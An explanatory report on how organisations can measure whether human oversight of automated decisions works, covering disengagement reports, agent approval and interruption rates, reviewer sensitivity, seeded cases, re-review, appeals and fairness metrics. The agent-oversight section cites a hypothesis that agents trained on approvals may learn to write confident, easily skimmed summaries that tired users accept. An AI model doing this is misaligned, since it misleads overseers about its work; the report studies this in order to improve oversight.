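Even a careful count of interventions depends on what qualifies as one, as California found with self-driving cars. Until 2026, companies testing these cars on public roads had to file a yearly report of every "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because of a detected failure of the technology, or because the test driver had to take control immediately to operate the car safely. The reports also had to include the miles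 each car drove autonomously, and the place, cause and initiator of each disengagement.

Journalists and companies used these reports to rank self-driving systems by miles per disengagement. Waymo (2019), Alphabet's self-driving car company, announced that it had halved its rate to one disengagement per 11,017 miles. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo's figure rose to 13,219 miles the next year, just ahead of its rival Cruise's 12,221. But by then Waymo was saying that the metric gave no relevant insight into how good its system was.

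The comparisons failed for several reasons. Cruise did all of its California testing in San Francisco, where congested streets require more interventions, while other companies also drove in suburbs and on freeways. Companies also differed in what they counted. A short test could produce a perfect score, as when Tesla reported a single autonomous journey of 12 miles with no disengagements. A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, said the department had never intended them to be used to compare companies.

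The metric could also change behaviour. Chris Urmson, head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that test drivers who felt judged on disengagements might hesitate to turn the system on in difficult situations. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. He said a company wanting to look good could drive easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing elsewhere. A low disengagement rate didn't rule out crashes, either. Bigelow (2018), in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, noted two months in which Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements, even as its rate was improving.

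An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Test drivers cover 10,000 miles and take control 100 times. Sixty of these takeovers are routine, such as those at the end of a shift, and 30 are precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. In eight cases the system is working normally but is about to do something dangerous, and in two it has malfunctioned.

| What counts as an intervention | Number | Miles per intervention |
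|---|---|---|
| Every takeover | 100 | 100 |
| Every takeover except routine ones | 40 | 250 |
| Takeovers that safety required | 10 | 1,000 |
| Takeovers after a malfunction | 2 | 5,000 |

California has since moved towards the narrowest of these definitions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April 2026. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies that test with a driver must report each time the driver takes over in response to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably. The monthly reports include the time, location and cause. Companies must report these failures even if a simulation predicts they would have been harmless. This duty begins 120 days after the regulations take effect.

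California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped the old reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes them as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The old definition was narrower, which suggests that even the regulator's understanding of what companies were counting didn't match its own rule.

The new rule should reduce the pressure on drivers to avoid harmless precautions, but it may also leave out useful information. In the example, it isn't clear that a company would have to report the eight dangerous situations without a malfunction, which are the ones that most resemble a wrong recommendation at the lender. The rule's definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", so what gets reported depends largely on how companies interpret those words. The DMV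 will also collect data on collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, which may reveal some of what the takeover count misses.

The lender could log every intervention with its reason and calculate the narrower counts from the full record. If it logged only the overrides it considered important, it couldn't recalculate earlier months after changing the definition.

### Approvals and interruptions with AI agents

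A person overseeing an AI agent can approve each step in advance, such as a file edit or a command, or let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's data from early 2026 show Claude Code users moving from approving to interrupting as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to around 9%.

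A dashboard that showed only approvals would make oversight appear to be declining, while one that showed only interruptions would make it appear that oversight was increasing or the agent was getting worse. Anthropic's explanation is that users change their strategy. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one on the spot, so they seldom need to interrupt.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 steps, four of them bad. A new user refuses two of the bad steps when the agent asks for permission. An experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts it at two of the bad steps. Both catch two errors, but the new user's interruption rate is zero and the experienced user's is 2%. Unlike a refusal, which always comes before the action, an interruption may come after the agent has done something harmful, such as deleting a file.

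The trend has other possible explanations. Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for each action, so some users may have been adjusting the product to preferences they already had, as Anthropic acknowledges in a text republished as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who complete 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than people who gave up after ten. And experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

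Mitchell and colleagues are much more pessimistic about the effects of experience, arguing that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Users facing a stream of requests stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they do less of the work, they lose skill and lose track of what is going on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

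If they are right, switching to interruptions is risky, because a user has to notice a problem before interrupting. But their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from self-reports. The rise in interruptions is some evidence against the simplest version of the argument, since users who had stopped watching altogether would interrupt less.

Both accounts could be partly right, because people interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's August 2026 data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to run a particular command. A user can reject a plan she considers safe because she wants a different feature. So experienced users may actively steer their agents and still miss dangerous commands, as most of the testers did. A single count of interruptions doesn't show whether users are changing the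 approach or stopping a dangerous command on a production database.

The 97% approval rate for agents also has a denominator problem, because it covers only the requests that users still saw. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A user who approves safe commands in advance so that she can concentrate on the rest will have a lower approval rate than one who clicks "yes" to everything, even though she has approved more commands without looking at them. In August, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for many users, so approval figures from before and after the change aren't comparable.

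Mitchell and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, that agents trained on users' approvals may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. The approval rate would then rise without any improvement in the agents' work or the users' attention.

An organisation that uses agents can learn more from its counts by recording why a person interrupted and whether the action had already taken effect. If most interruptions for safety reasons come before any damage is done, the looser style of oversight is probably working for the problems that people notice. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. A low approval count is not a concern if, for example, a user lets an agent reformat text unsupervised but opens the details before it touches customer records, because she is checking the riskier action.

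## Testing whether the interventions were right

To find out which recommendations were wrong, the lender needs a third answer to compare with the AI's and the reviewer's. It can plant cases whose answer it already knows, have someone else decide real cases again, wait to see whether borrowers repay, or look at which decisions are overturned on appeal.

### Noticing errors and being willing to object

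A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may not have noticed anything wrong, or she may have had doubts and let it through. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate the two using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick up faint signals such as a quiet tone. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Response bias is how readily she objects when she sees some evidence of an error. ("Bias" here only means a leaning towards one answer, not discrimination.)

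In this theory, each file arouses a certain amount of suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more of it on average, but some errors look fine and some sound recommendations look odd. The reviewer overrides whenever her suspicion passes a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong recommendations and for right ones. The criterion, c, is the level at which she objects, so a high c means that she needs a lot of evidence. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas, which for the lender's rates become:

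d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(2.5%) is about −2.

Between the lender's first and second months, d′ rose from about 1.8 to about 3.6, while c stayed at about 1.1. The reviewers had become much better at spotting errors but were hardly more willing to object.

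The same formulas show what would have happened if the first month's reviewers had changed only their willingness to object:

| | c | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1.1 | 40% | 2.1% | 500 |
| Same ability, more willing to object | 0.5 | 65% | 8.2% | about 960 |
| Same ability, less willing to object | 1.7 | 22% | 0.5% | about 440 |
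| Second month, with better ability | 1.1 | 76% | 0.2% | 140 |

The more willing reviewers catch about 126 more errors than in the first month but introduce about 582 more. That is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least 4.6 times as much harm as introducing one. If only the number of errors matters, the less willing reviewers are close to the best that people of their ability could do, and they still leave 440 errors. To get down to 140, the lender has to improve the reviewers' ability.

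#### Training and incentives

Training mainly improves sensitivity, while incentives mainly change response bias. A reviewer who learns that the AI misreads part-time income can spot errors she used to miss. If her manager blames her for wrong overrides, she will want stronger evidence before she objects, but she won't be any better at spotting errors. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) treats the criterion as a result of how good or bad each outcome would be. Training can also change response bias. A course that only warns people that the AI is often wrong will probably just make them object more.

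In Benk and Miller's experiment, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, some of them with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They first practised with feedback, and afterwards all the groups were better at telling whether the theme was present. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present, but their overall accuracy was about the same as everyone else's. They made different errors, which an accuracy figure alone would not have shown. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but they needed about as much evidence as others to say it was. These were word puzzles, so it's hard to say how large such effects would be among loan reviewers.

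Paying raters for accuracy may not improve it much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a test in which raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were accurate. The bonus did not significantly raise their accuracy, with or without AI assistance, and it did not reduce their over-reliance on the AI.

People seem to choose differently when the consequences they face for a decision change. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One plausible reason is that a judge who follows a lenient recommendation can share the blame if the release goes badly.

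People also differ in how willing they are to object. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people were asked to correct labels that an AI had suggested, and those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected, even though the task had objective answers.

How readily people question a decision also depends on the type of decision. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, taught people a rule for who deserved a pay rise and then asked them to flag decisions that might be discriminatory. Whether a decision harmed the employee had a small effect on people's sensitivity but a large effect on their response bias. They were more ready to suspect a refusal than an undeserved rise. Loan reviewers might likewise question refusals more than approvals, even though a loan that someone can't repay can do more harm than a refusal. The lender should therefore calculate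 its detection rate separately for each kind of recommendation.

### Seeded cases

The quickest way to measure detection is to place cases with recommendations known to be wrong in the review queue. Airports have long done this with threat image projection. Real bombs and guns are so rare that a security officer could work for years without seeing one, so the system adds recorded X-ray images of threats to between 1% and 4% of bags. When the officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was projected. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image.

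The lender could do something similar:

1. Collect recommendations that are known to be wrong. Confirmed errors from earlier months are best, with the names and personal details changed.
2. Ask two experts to work out the right decision independently, and drop any case on which they disagree.
3. Add the cases to the queue at random times, in the same format as real applications.
4. Record what the reviewer decides, and remove the case before anyone sends a letter or pays out a loan.
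5. Tell the reviewer the result, and don't use the case again with her team.

Suppose the lender seeds 50 cases in the first month and the reviewers override 35 of them. The estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 81%. At 4.8 minutes per case, reviewing them takes only about four hours, not counting the time to prepare them.

The reviewers' true detection rate that month was 40%, far outside the interval. The interval accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the seeded errors were easier to spot than real ones.

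Airports have the same problem. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 projected images. The officers judged that 34% showed a visible artefact, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65% of images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of images of bags. A lender that edits files could produce similar clues, such as a payslip whose total doesn't match the rest of the application, and reviewers might learn to look for them.

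#### What the airport results support

Seeded cases can still show who is better at the job. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more projected threats also tended to catch more real items. But they caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones, so an officer's score on projections may overstate the share of real threats they would catch.

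For the lender, changes in the seeded detection rate are therefore more informative than its level. A fall from 70% to 45% would be worrying even if neither figure matched the rate for real errors, as long as the seeded cases were equally difficult both times.

Comparing individuals takes many more cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per officer were enough for a rough comparison if the images were difficult enough. They recommend higher reliability when the result has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, which took about 160 to 320 projections per officer, depending on the period. If the lender seeded 2.9% of its queue, as this airport did, each of its 20 reviewers would get about 14 or 15 cases a month, and reaching even 100 each would take about seven months. With 50 cases a month in total, the lender can assess only the team.

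The scores also became less useful over the four years, because the average rose towards 90% and left less difference between officers. The officers may have improved or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average gets close to 90%.

A reviewer can also score high on seeded errors by objecting to everything. The airport's system counted hits and misses but had no usable false alarm rate, so an officer who reported every bag would have scored 100%. The lender should also seed some unusual applications that the AI got right, or get the false override rate from blind re-review.

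Seeding can change the behaviour it measures, because people are less ready to report errors they rarely see. Airports welcome this effect, since it keeps officers alert. At the lender, 50 seeded cases would add only a tenth to the 500 real errors. If the AI made just 50 errors a month, 50 seeded cases would double the number reviewers see, and might make them more watchful than they would be without seeding. Reviewers should know that the lender uses seeded cases, as the airport's officers did, but not which cases are seeded.

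### Blind re-review

Blind re-review uses the errors that the AI actually makes, so it avoids the problem of unrealistic cases. The lender can estimate its detection rate for the first month as follows:

1. Take all 400 overrides and a random sample of 400 from the 9,600 accepted recommendations.
2. Mix the 800 files together and remove the recommendation, the score and the first reviewer's decision. Otherwise, the second reviewer may guess which files were overrides and expect to find errors there.
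3. Have someone who didn't handle the case decide it from the file as it stood at the time.
4. Compare the second decision with the AI's recommendation.
5. Multiply the errors found in the accepted sample by 24, because 9,600 is 24 times 400.

The second reviewers find that 200 of the overrides replaced a wrong recommendation. Among the 400 accepted recommendations they find 12 wrong ones, or 3%. That makes an estimated 288 missed errors in all, so

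estimated detection rate = 200 / (200 + 288) = 41%.

The true figure was 40%. The estimate came close to it with a little luck, because it depends heavily on the 12 errors found in the sample of 400. Based on that sample, the true error rate among accepted recommendations could reasonably be from about 1.7% to 5.2%, or between 165 and 496 missed errors. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from about 29% to 55%.

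To narrow this range, the lender would have to sample more of the accepted recommendations, because it has already checked all the overrides. If it checked 1,600 accepted recommendations and found 48 errors, the range would shrink to about 34% to 48%. It could reach 1,600 by combining four months of samples, provided that the model and the reviewers' working conditions stayed the same.

From the same 800 files, override precision is 200 / 400, or 50%, and the estimated false override rate is 200 / (200 + 9,312), or 2.1%.

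At 4.8 minutes each, the 800 files take 64 hours, or 8% of the reviewers' monthly time. This workload is probably the main reason a dashboard would leave out the detection rate.

#### When the second reviewer is wrong

Small mistakes in re-review can greatly distort the estimates. Suppose the second reviewers wrongly object to just 1% of the accepted recommendations that were right. That adds about four false errors to the sample, so only eight of the 12 are real. The corrected estimate is then 192 missed errors and a detection rate of 51%. The lender can reduce this problem with little extra work by sending only the 12 apparent errors to a third person, who also doesn't see the earlier decisions. This won't find errors that the second reviewers missed, so a few of the other 388 files should go to the third person as well.

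A second reviewer may also share the first one's blind spots. If the lender's training materials teach reviewers to undervalue self-employed income, both will refuse the same good applicants, and their agreement will look like accuracy. An outsider, such as an experienced underwriter from another lender, could help catch these errors.

Re-review is even harder when people don't agree on the right answer, as with fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a provider of recruitment AI that defines fairness as meeting its own minimum selection rates for minority groups, and they ask whether the employer's overseer would be bound by that definition. Second reviewers who apply different standards could produce quite different detection rates from the same files. The lender should write down its standard before re-review starts and, if the standard later changes, shouldn't compare results from before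 and after the change.

### Later outcomes

The lender can also judge decisions by whether borrowers repay. It links each decision to the borrower's repayments and compares default rates between groups of similar loans over a fixed period, such as two years. For example, it might compare loans that reviewers approved against the AI's advice with AI-recommended loans that had similar risk scores. This costs little because lenders already track repayments, but the results arrive only after that period, when the lender may well be using a different model.

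One default doesn't show that approving the loan was a mistake. If a lender makes 100 sound loans, each with a 3% risk of default, about three borrowers will default. A much higher default rate among loans approved by override than among similar loans would be evidence of a problem.

The larger difficulty is that the lender learns the outcome only for the loans it makes, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose that 180 of the 400 overrides changed a refusal into an approval and 220 changed an approval into a refusal. The lender can eventually see how the 180 loans turned out, but it will never know whether the 220 people it refused would have repaid.

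Filling this gap with the outcomes of similar applicants who did get loans can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same poor score and reviewers approve 100 of them, of whom ten default. If the reviewers chose those 100 because of something reassuring in their files, more than 10% of the other 900 would probably have defaulted, though the share could be lower if the reviewers chose badly.

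The most direct solution is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the lender would otherwise refuse. This costs money and can harm borrowers who cannot repay, so it suits small loans to borderline applicants. Researchers studying bail have found two other solutions.

#### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In American bail hearings, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, often with a risk score and recommendation from an algorithm. If the judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime.

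Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They relied on two facts: judges in the same shift get defendants more or less at random, and some judges release many more than others. The lender could use the same method if it assigned applications to reviewers at random. Among applicants with similar scores, a reviewer who approves 70% might have a default rate of 4%, one who approves 80% a rate of 5%, and one who approves 90% a rate of 6%. Extending the line suggests that about 7% would default if the lender approved everyone. The lender can then estimate how many defaults there would have been if the AI had chosen which loans to approve.

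The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look worse just for being more lenient. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

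The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the less skilled judges did, and for similar kinds of defendants, so their override rates would not have identified them. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to factors such as mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The less skilled judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

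A method like this needs a lot of data; the judges averaged about 600 cases each. The estimates also depend on how accurate the line remains when extended beyond the most lenient judge.

#### Showing the recommendation at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges chose between releasing defendants without a deposit and requiring cash bail, a deposit that defendants must pay to be released. The judges saw the algorithm's recommendation in a random half of the 1,891 hearings.

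Random assignment gets around selective labels in a neat way. Suppose the lender shows reviewers the AI's recommendation for a random 5,000 of its applications and hides it for the other 5,000. Reviewers approve 3,500 in each half:

| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 3,395 | 3,360 |
| Approved and defaulted | 105 | 140 |
| Refused | 1,500 | 1,500 |

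Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But because the lender split the applications at random, each half contains about the same number of people who would repay. If 35 more of them got loans in the first half, then about 35 fewer of them were wrongly refused. There were also 35 fewer bad loans, so showing the recommendation prevented about 70 errors. The lender learns this without knowing the total number of errors in either half. (With real data it would also have to allow for chance, which could explain a difference of this size.)

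In Dane County, judges disagreed with the algorithm's recommendation in about 30% of the cases where they hadn't seen it and about 24% of those where they had, but their error rate was about the same either way. Following the algorithm every time would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judges, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who wouldn't have caused any trouble.

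This appears to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm, but the studies covered different places and tools and made different comparisons. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judges imposed it in about 25%. Some of the algorithm's errors therefore came from its stricter threshold, and a more lenient one might have removed them. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate fixed. In signal detection terms, they compared something close to sensitivity, while the Dane County error rate combines sensitivity with response bias. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than judges do and still make more errors because someone set its threshold badly.

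Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on risk assessment tools in courts and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. Judges often override the tools, and there is still little evidence about when this improves decisions. Judges may have information that the tool lacks, such as whether a defendant shows remorse, but irrelevant factors such as tiredness can also affect them.

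#### Call workers and a faulty score

A study of a child abuse hotline gives a more favourable picture of overrides. Call workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the software show a score that was too high or too low. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova could later compare the scores shown with the ones workers should have seen. The fault had in effect created seeded cases with realistic files.

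After workers started using the tool, their decisions generally moved closer to its scores, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This was true even when an override needed a supervisor's approval, so they weren't simply accepting whatever the tool showed them.

The result measures whether the workers resisted miscalculated scores. Even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a family, so the result doesn't prove that their overrides protected children. The workers also faced a different kind of error from the judges in the bail studies. Their tool had malfunctioned, and they could check its score against the caller's account and other records, whereas most of the judges were trying to improve on a tool that was working normally. People may well be better at noticing that a system has broken than at improving on one that works, so an organisation should test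 its reviewers on both.

### Appeals

Appeals cost the lender less than any of the other tests, because applicants do much of the work. The lender divides the number of decisions it reversed by the number of appeals, and records why each decision changed. The reason matters because some reversals don't reveal an error. If an applicant sends in a new payslip, the original refusal may have been right on the evidence available then.

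The main weakness, as the lender's first month showed, is that most wrongly refused applicants never appeal, and those who do aren't typical. People who are sure of their case and know how to write a formal complaint are more likely to appeal than people who are ill, busy or unaware that they can.

The share of appealed decisions that are reversed can be a misleading measure of an algorithm's error rate, because it leaves out decisions that nobody appealed. In 2023, patients' families sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that it had a 90% error rate, a disputed figure based on the reversal of more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and that the company doesn't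 use it to make coverage decisions.

Even if both percentages are correct, they aren't enough to calculate an error rate. Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims, patients appeal 200 of these denials, and the insurer reverses 180. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, at least 180 denials were wrong and at least 20 were right, so the error rate is between 0.18% and 99.98%. The reversals are a good reason to investigate the other 99,800 denials, and a blind re-review of a few hundred of them would narrow the range greatly.

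The reversal rate can also be high when very few decisions are wrong. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about content moderation and how many decisions they reverse. Suppose a platform removes a million posts. Of these, 990,000 are spam, and the spammers don't complain. Ordinary users wrote the other 10,000, and half of those removals are mistakes. If 2,000 users complain and 1,000 win, the platform reverses 50% of the decisions that users challenge, although only 0.5% of its removals were wrong. Another platform that hides its complaint form could report far fewer reversals without making fewer mistakes.

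The law also requires platforms to report separate indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. A platform that used its reversals to measure accuracy would treat every unchallenged removal as correct. In the example, it would report an error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the real rate.

Appeals are better for finding types of error than for estimating how many errors there are. If 12 of the lender's 30 successful appeals involve income from a second job, someone should check how the AI handles second jobs. The lender could then seed cases of that kind or look for them in re-review.

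### Comparing the pair with the AI alone and the human alone

Even a good detection rate doesn't show that review is worthwhile. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To test for synergy, the lender needs error rates for the AI alone, the reviewer alone and the two together. In their report on the 2025 seminar, Langer and colleagues also list the AI's performance with and without oversight among the measures to collect.

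The lender can get all three from its test in which reviewers decided 500 random cases before seeing the recommendation. Suppose blind re-review now shows who was right in the 50 cases where they first disagreed with the AI:

| | Reviewer kept her answer | Reviewer switched to the AI's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer was right | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| AI was right | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

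In seven other cases, the reviewer and the AI agreed and were both wrong. The AI alone therefore made 25 errors (18 + 7), or 5%. The reviewers alone made 39 (32 + 7), or 7.8%. Together they made 25, or 5%, which was fewer than the reviewers made alone but the same number as the AI made alone.

The table also shows why reviewers missed errors. Of the AI's 25 errors, they corrected ten. They never noticed seven, and better training might help them catch these. In the other eight cases, they had first judged correctly but changed their minds when they saw the AI's recommendation. For those eight, the lender should look at how the screen presents the recommendation and at what happens to people who override it. If the reviewers had always known whether to trust themselves or the AI when the two disagreed, only seven errors would have remained.

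Experiments suggest that the lender's result is common. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to do well where people alone were better than the AI. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, this isn't surprising, since organisations mostly adopt an AI because it could outperform people, and then expect those same people to know when it is wrong.

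The experiments in that meta-analysis were published between 2020 and 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to what current AI can do. Newer evidence is narrower. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review covers only criminal courts, where most of the tools are simple statistical formulas, and it finds mixed results in comparisons of algorithms with judges. Benk and Miller's experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between people with and without AI help. None of these studies establishes how much a reviewer adds to a particular system, so the lender has to run its own comparison.

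Review that adds nothing in an ordinary month may still be valuable in a bad one. Suppose a faulty update makes 3,000 of the 10,000 recommendations wrong, and the reviewers keep their first-month detection and false override rates. They would correct 1,200 errors and introduce about 147, leaving about 1,950 errors instead of 3,000. A comparison based only on normal months would miss this benefit. The lender can estimate it by running a drill with seeded cases that imitate a faulty update.

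## Measuring bias in recommendations, interventions and outcomes

Reviewers can change who is harmed by errors without changing the total number of errors. To detect this, the lender has to compare AI recommendations, reviewer overrides and final outcomes across groups of applicants.

### Fair recommendations, unequal results

Suppose that in one month half of the lender's 10,000 applicants belong to group A and half to group B. The AI recommends approving 50% of each group. Reviewers accept every recommendation to decline but reverse some of the approvals:

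| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| AI recommends approval | 2,500 (50%) | 2,500 (50%) |
| Reviewers reverse the approval | 100 (4% of approvals) | 300 (12% of approvals) |
| Final approvals | 2,400 (48%) | 2,200 (44%) |

A metric that covers only the AI's recommendations shows perfect parity between the groups. The override rate is 4% (400 in 10,000), the same as in the lender's first two months. Readers can't tell from either figure that reviewers reversed approvals three times as often for group B. An audit of only the tool's output, such as those under New York City's Local Law 144, could also miss this difference.

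The gap may mean that the reviewers are biased, or that the AI recommended too many bad loans in group B and the reviewers caught them. Blind re-review can show which if the lender reports the results by group. Suppose it finds that 60 of the 100 reversals in group A replaced a wrong recommendation, but only 90 of the 300 in group B. The reviewers then refused 40 qualified applicants in group A and 210 in group B. If instead 270 of the 300 had replaced wrong recommendations, the AI would have been the problem, and its equal approval rates would have concealed that. The second reviewers should not see names or other clues to an applicant's group, or they may repeat the first reviewers' bias.

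The lender should also count overrides in each direction separately. If reviewers had turned 300 of group B's approvals into refusals and 300 of its refusals into approvals, the final approval rate would still have been 50%, even though the overrides would have changed the decisions for 600 people.

### Three fairness metrics

The impact ratio, which New York's bias audits also report, is a group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group. For group B's final decisions it is 44 / 48, or 0.92. It shows whether the groups get loans at similar rates, and the lender needs only its decision log and each applicant's group to calculate it.

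Equal error rates require two comparisons. If a "positive" is a prediction that someone will default, which leads the AI to recommend declining, then:

false positive rate = applicants declined who would have repaid / all applicants who would have repaid

miss rate = applicants approved who would default / all applicants who would default

Comparing false positive rates across groups shows whether reliable applicants from one group are wrongly refused more often than those from another. Comparing miss rates shows whether the AI is more lenient towards unreliable applicants from one group.

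Equal predictive value looks at the same decisions from the lender's side:

predictive value = applicants declined who would have defaulted / all applicants declined

It answers the question of whether a recommendation to decline is equally reliable for each group.

The lender can calculate all of these for the AI's recommendations and again for the final decisions. Error rates and predictive value are harder to get because of the selective labels problem.

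### Why the metrics conflict

An AI usually can't satisfy all of these metrics at once. Suppose 30% of applicants in group A would default and 15% in group B. For both groups the predictive value is 0.6 and the miss rate is 0.4. With 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 150 |
| Would default, and AI declines (60%) | 180 | 90 |
| All applicants AI declines | 300 | 150 |
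| Would repay, but AI declines | 120 | 60 |
| Would repay | 700 | 850 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 7% |

The AI declines 180 of group A's 300 defaulters. These make up 60% of the people it declines in that group, so it declines 300 in total, including 120 who would have repaid. Those 120 are 17% of the group's 700 reliable applicants, compared with 7% in group B by the same calculation. A reliable applicant in group A is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly declined as one in group B, even though a recommendation to decline is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

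Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the relationship as one equation, where p is the base rate, here the share of a group that would default:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value × (1 − miss rate)

If predictive value and miss rate are the same for both groups but the default rate p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the AI never declines a reliable applicant or never declines a defaulter. Cutting group A's false positive rate to 7% without changing its miss rate would give the groups equal error rates but unequal predictive values, with a recommendation to decline being right about 78% of the time for group A and 60% for group B.

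This equation explains the best-known dispute about algorithmic bias, which concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be correct. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

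A more accurate AI makes the conflict less severe. If the lender's predictive value rose from 0.6 to 0.9 for both groups and the miss rate stayed at 0.4, the false positive rates would be about 3% and 1%, and the gap between them would shrink from ten percentage points to less than two.

### Choosing a metric

The choice of metric depends on the harm the lender is trying to prevent. If that harm is wrongful refusal, the false positive rate is the natural metric, because its denominator is the number of people who could be wrongly refused.

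One argument for comparing predictive value instead is that the reviewer sees the recommendation but doesn't know whether the applicant would repay. If "decline" is right 78% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, she has a reason to override it more often for the second group. Doing so would treat applicants differently because of their group, which may be illegal. Equal predictive value removes this reason, but reliable applicants in group A are still wrongly refused more often.

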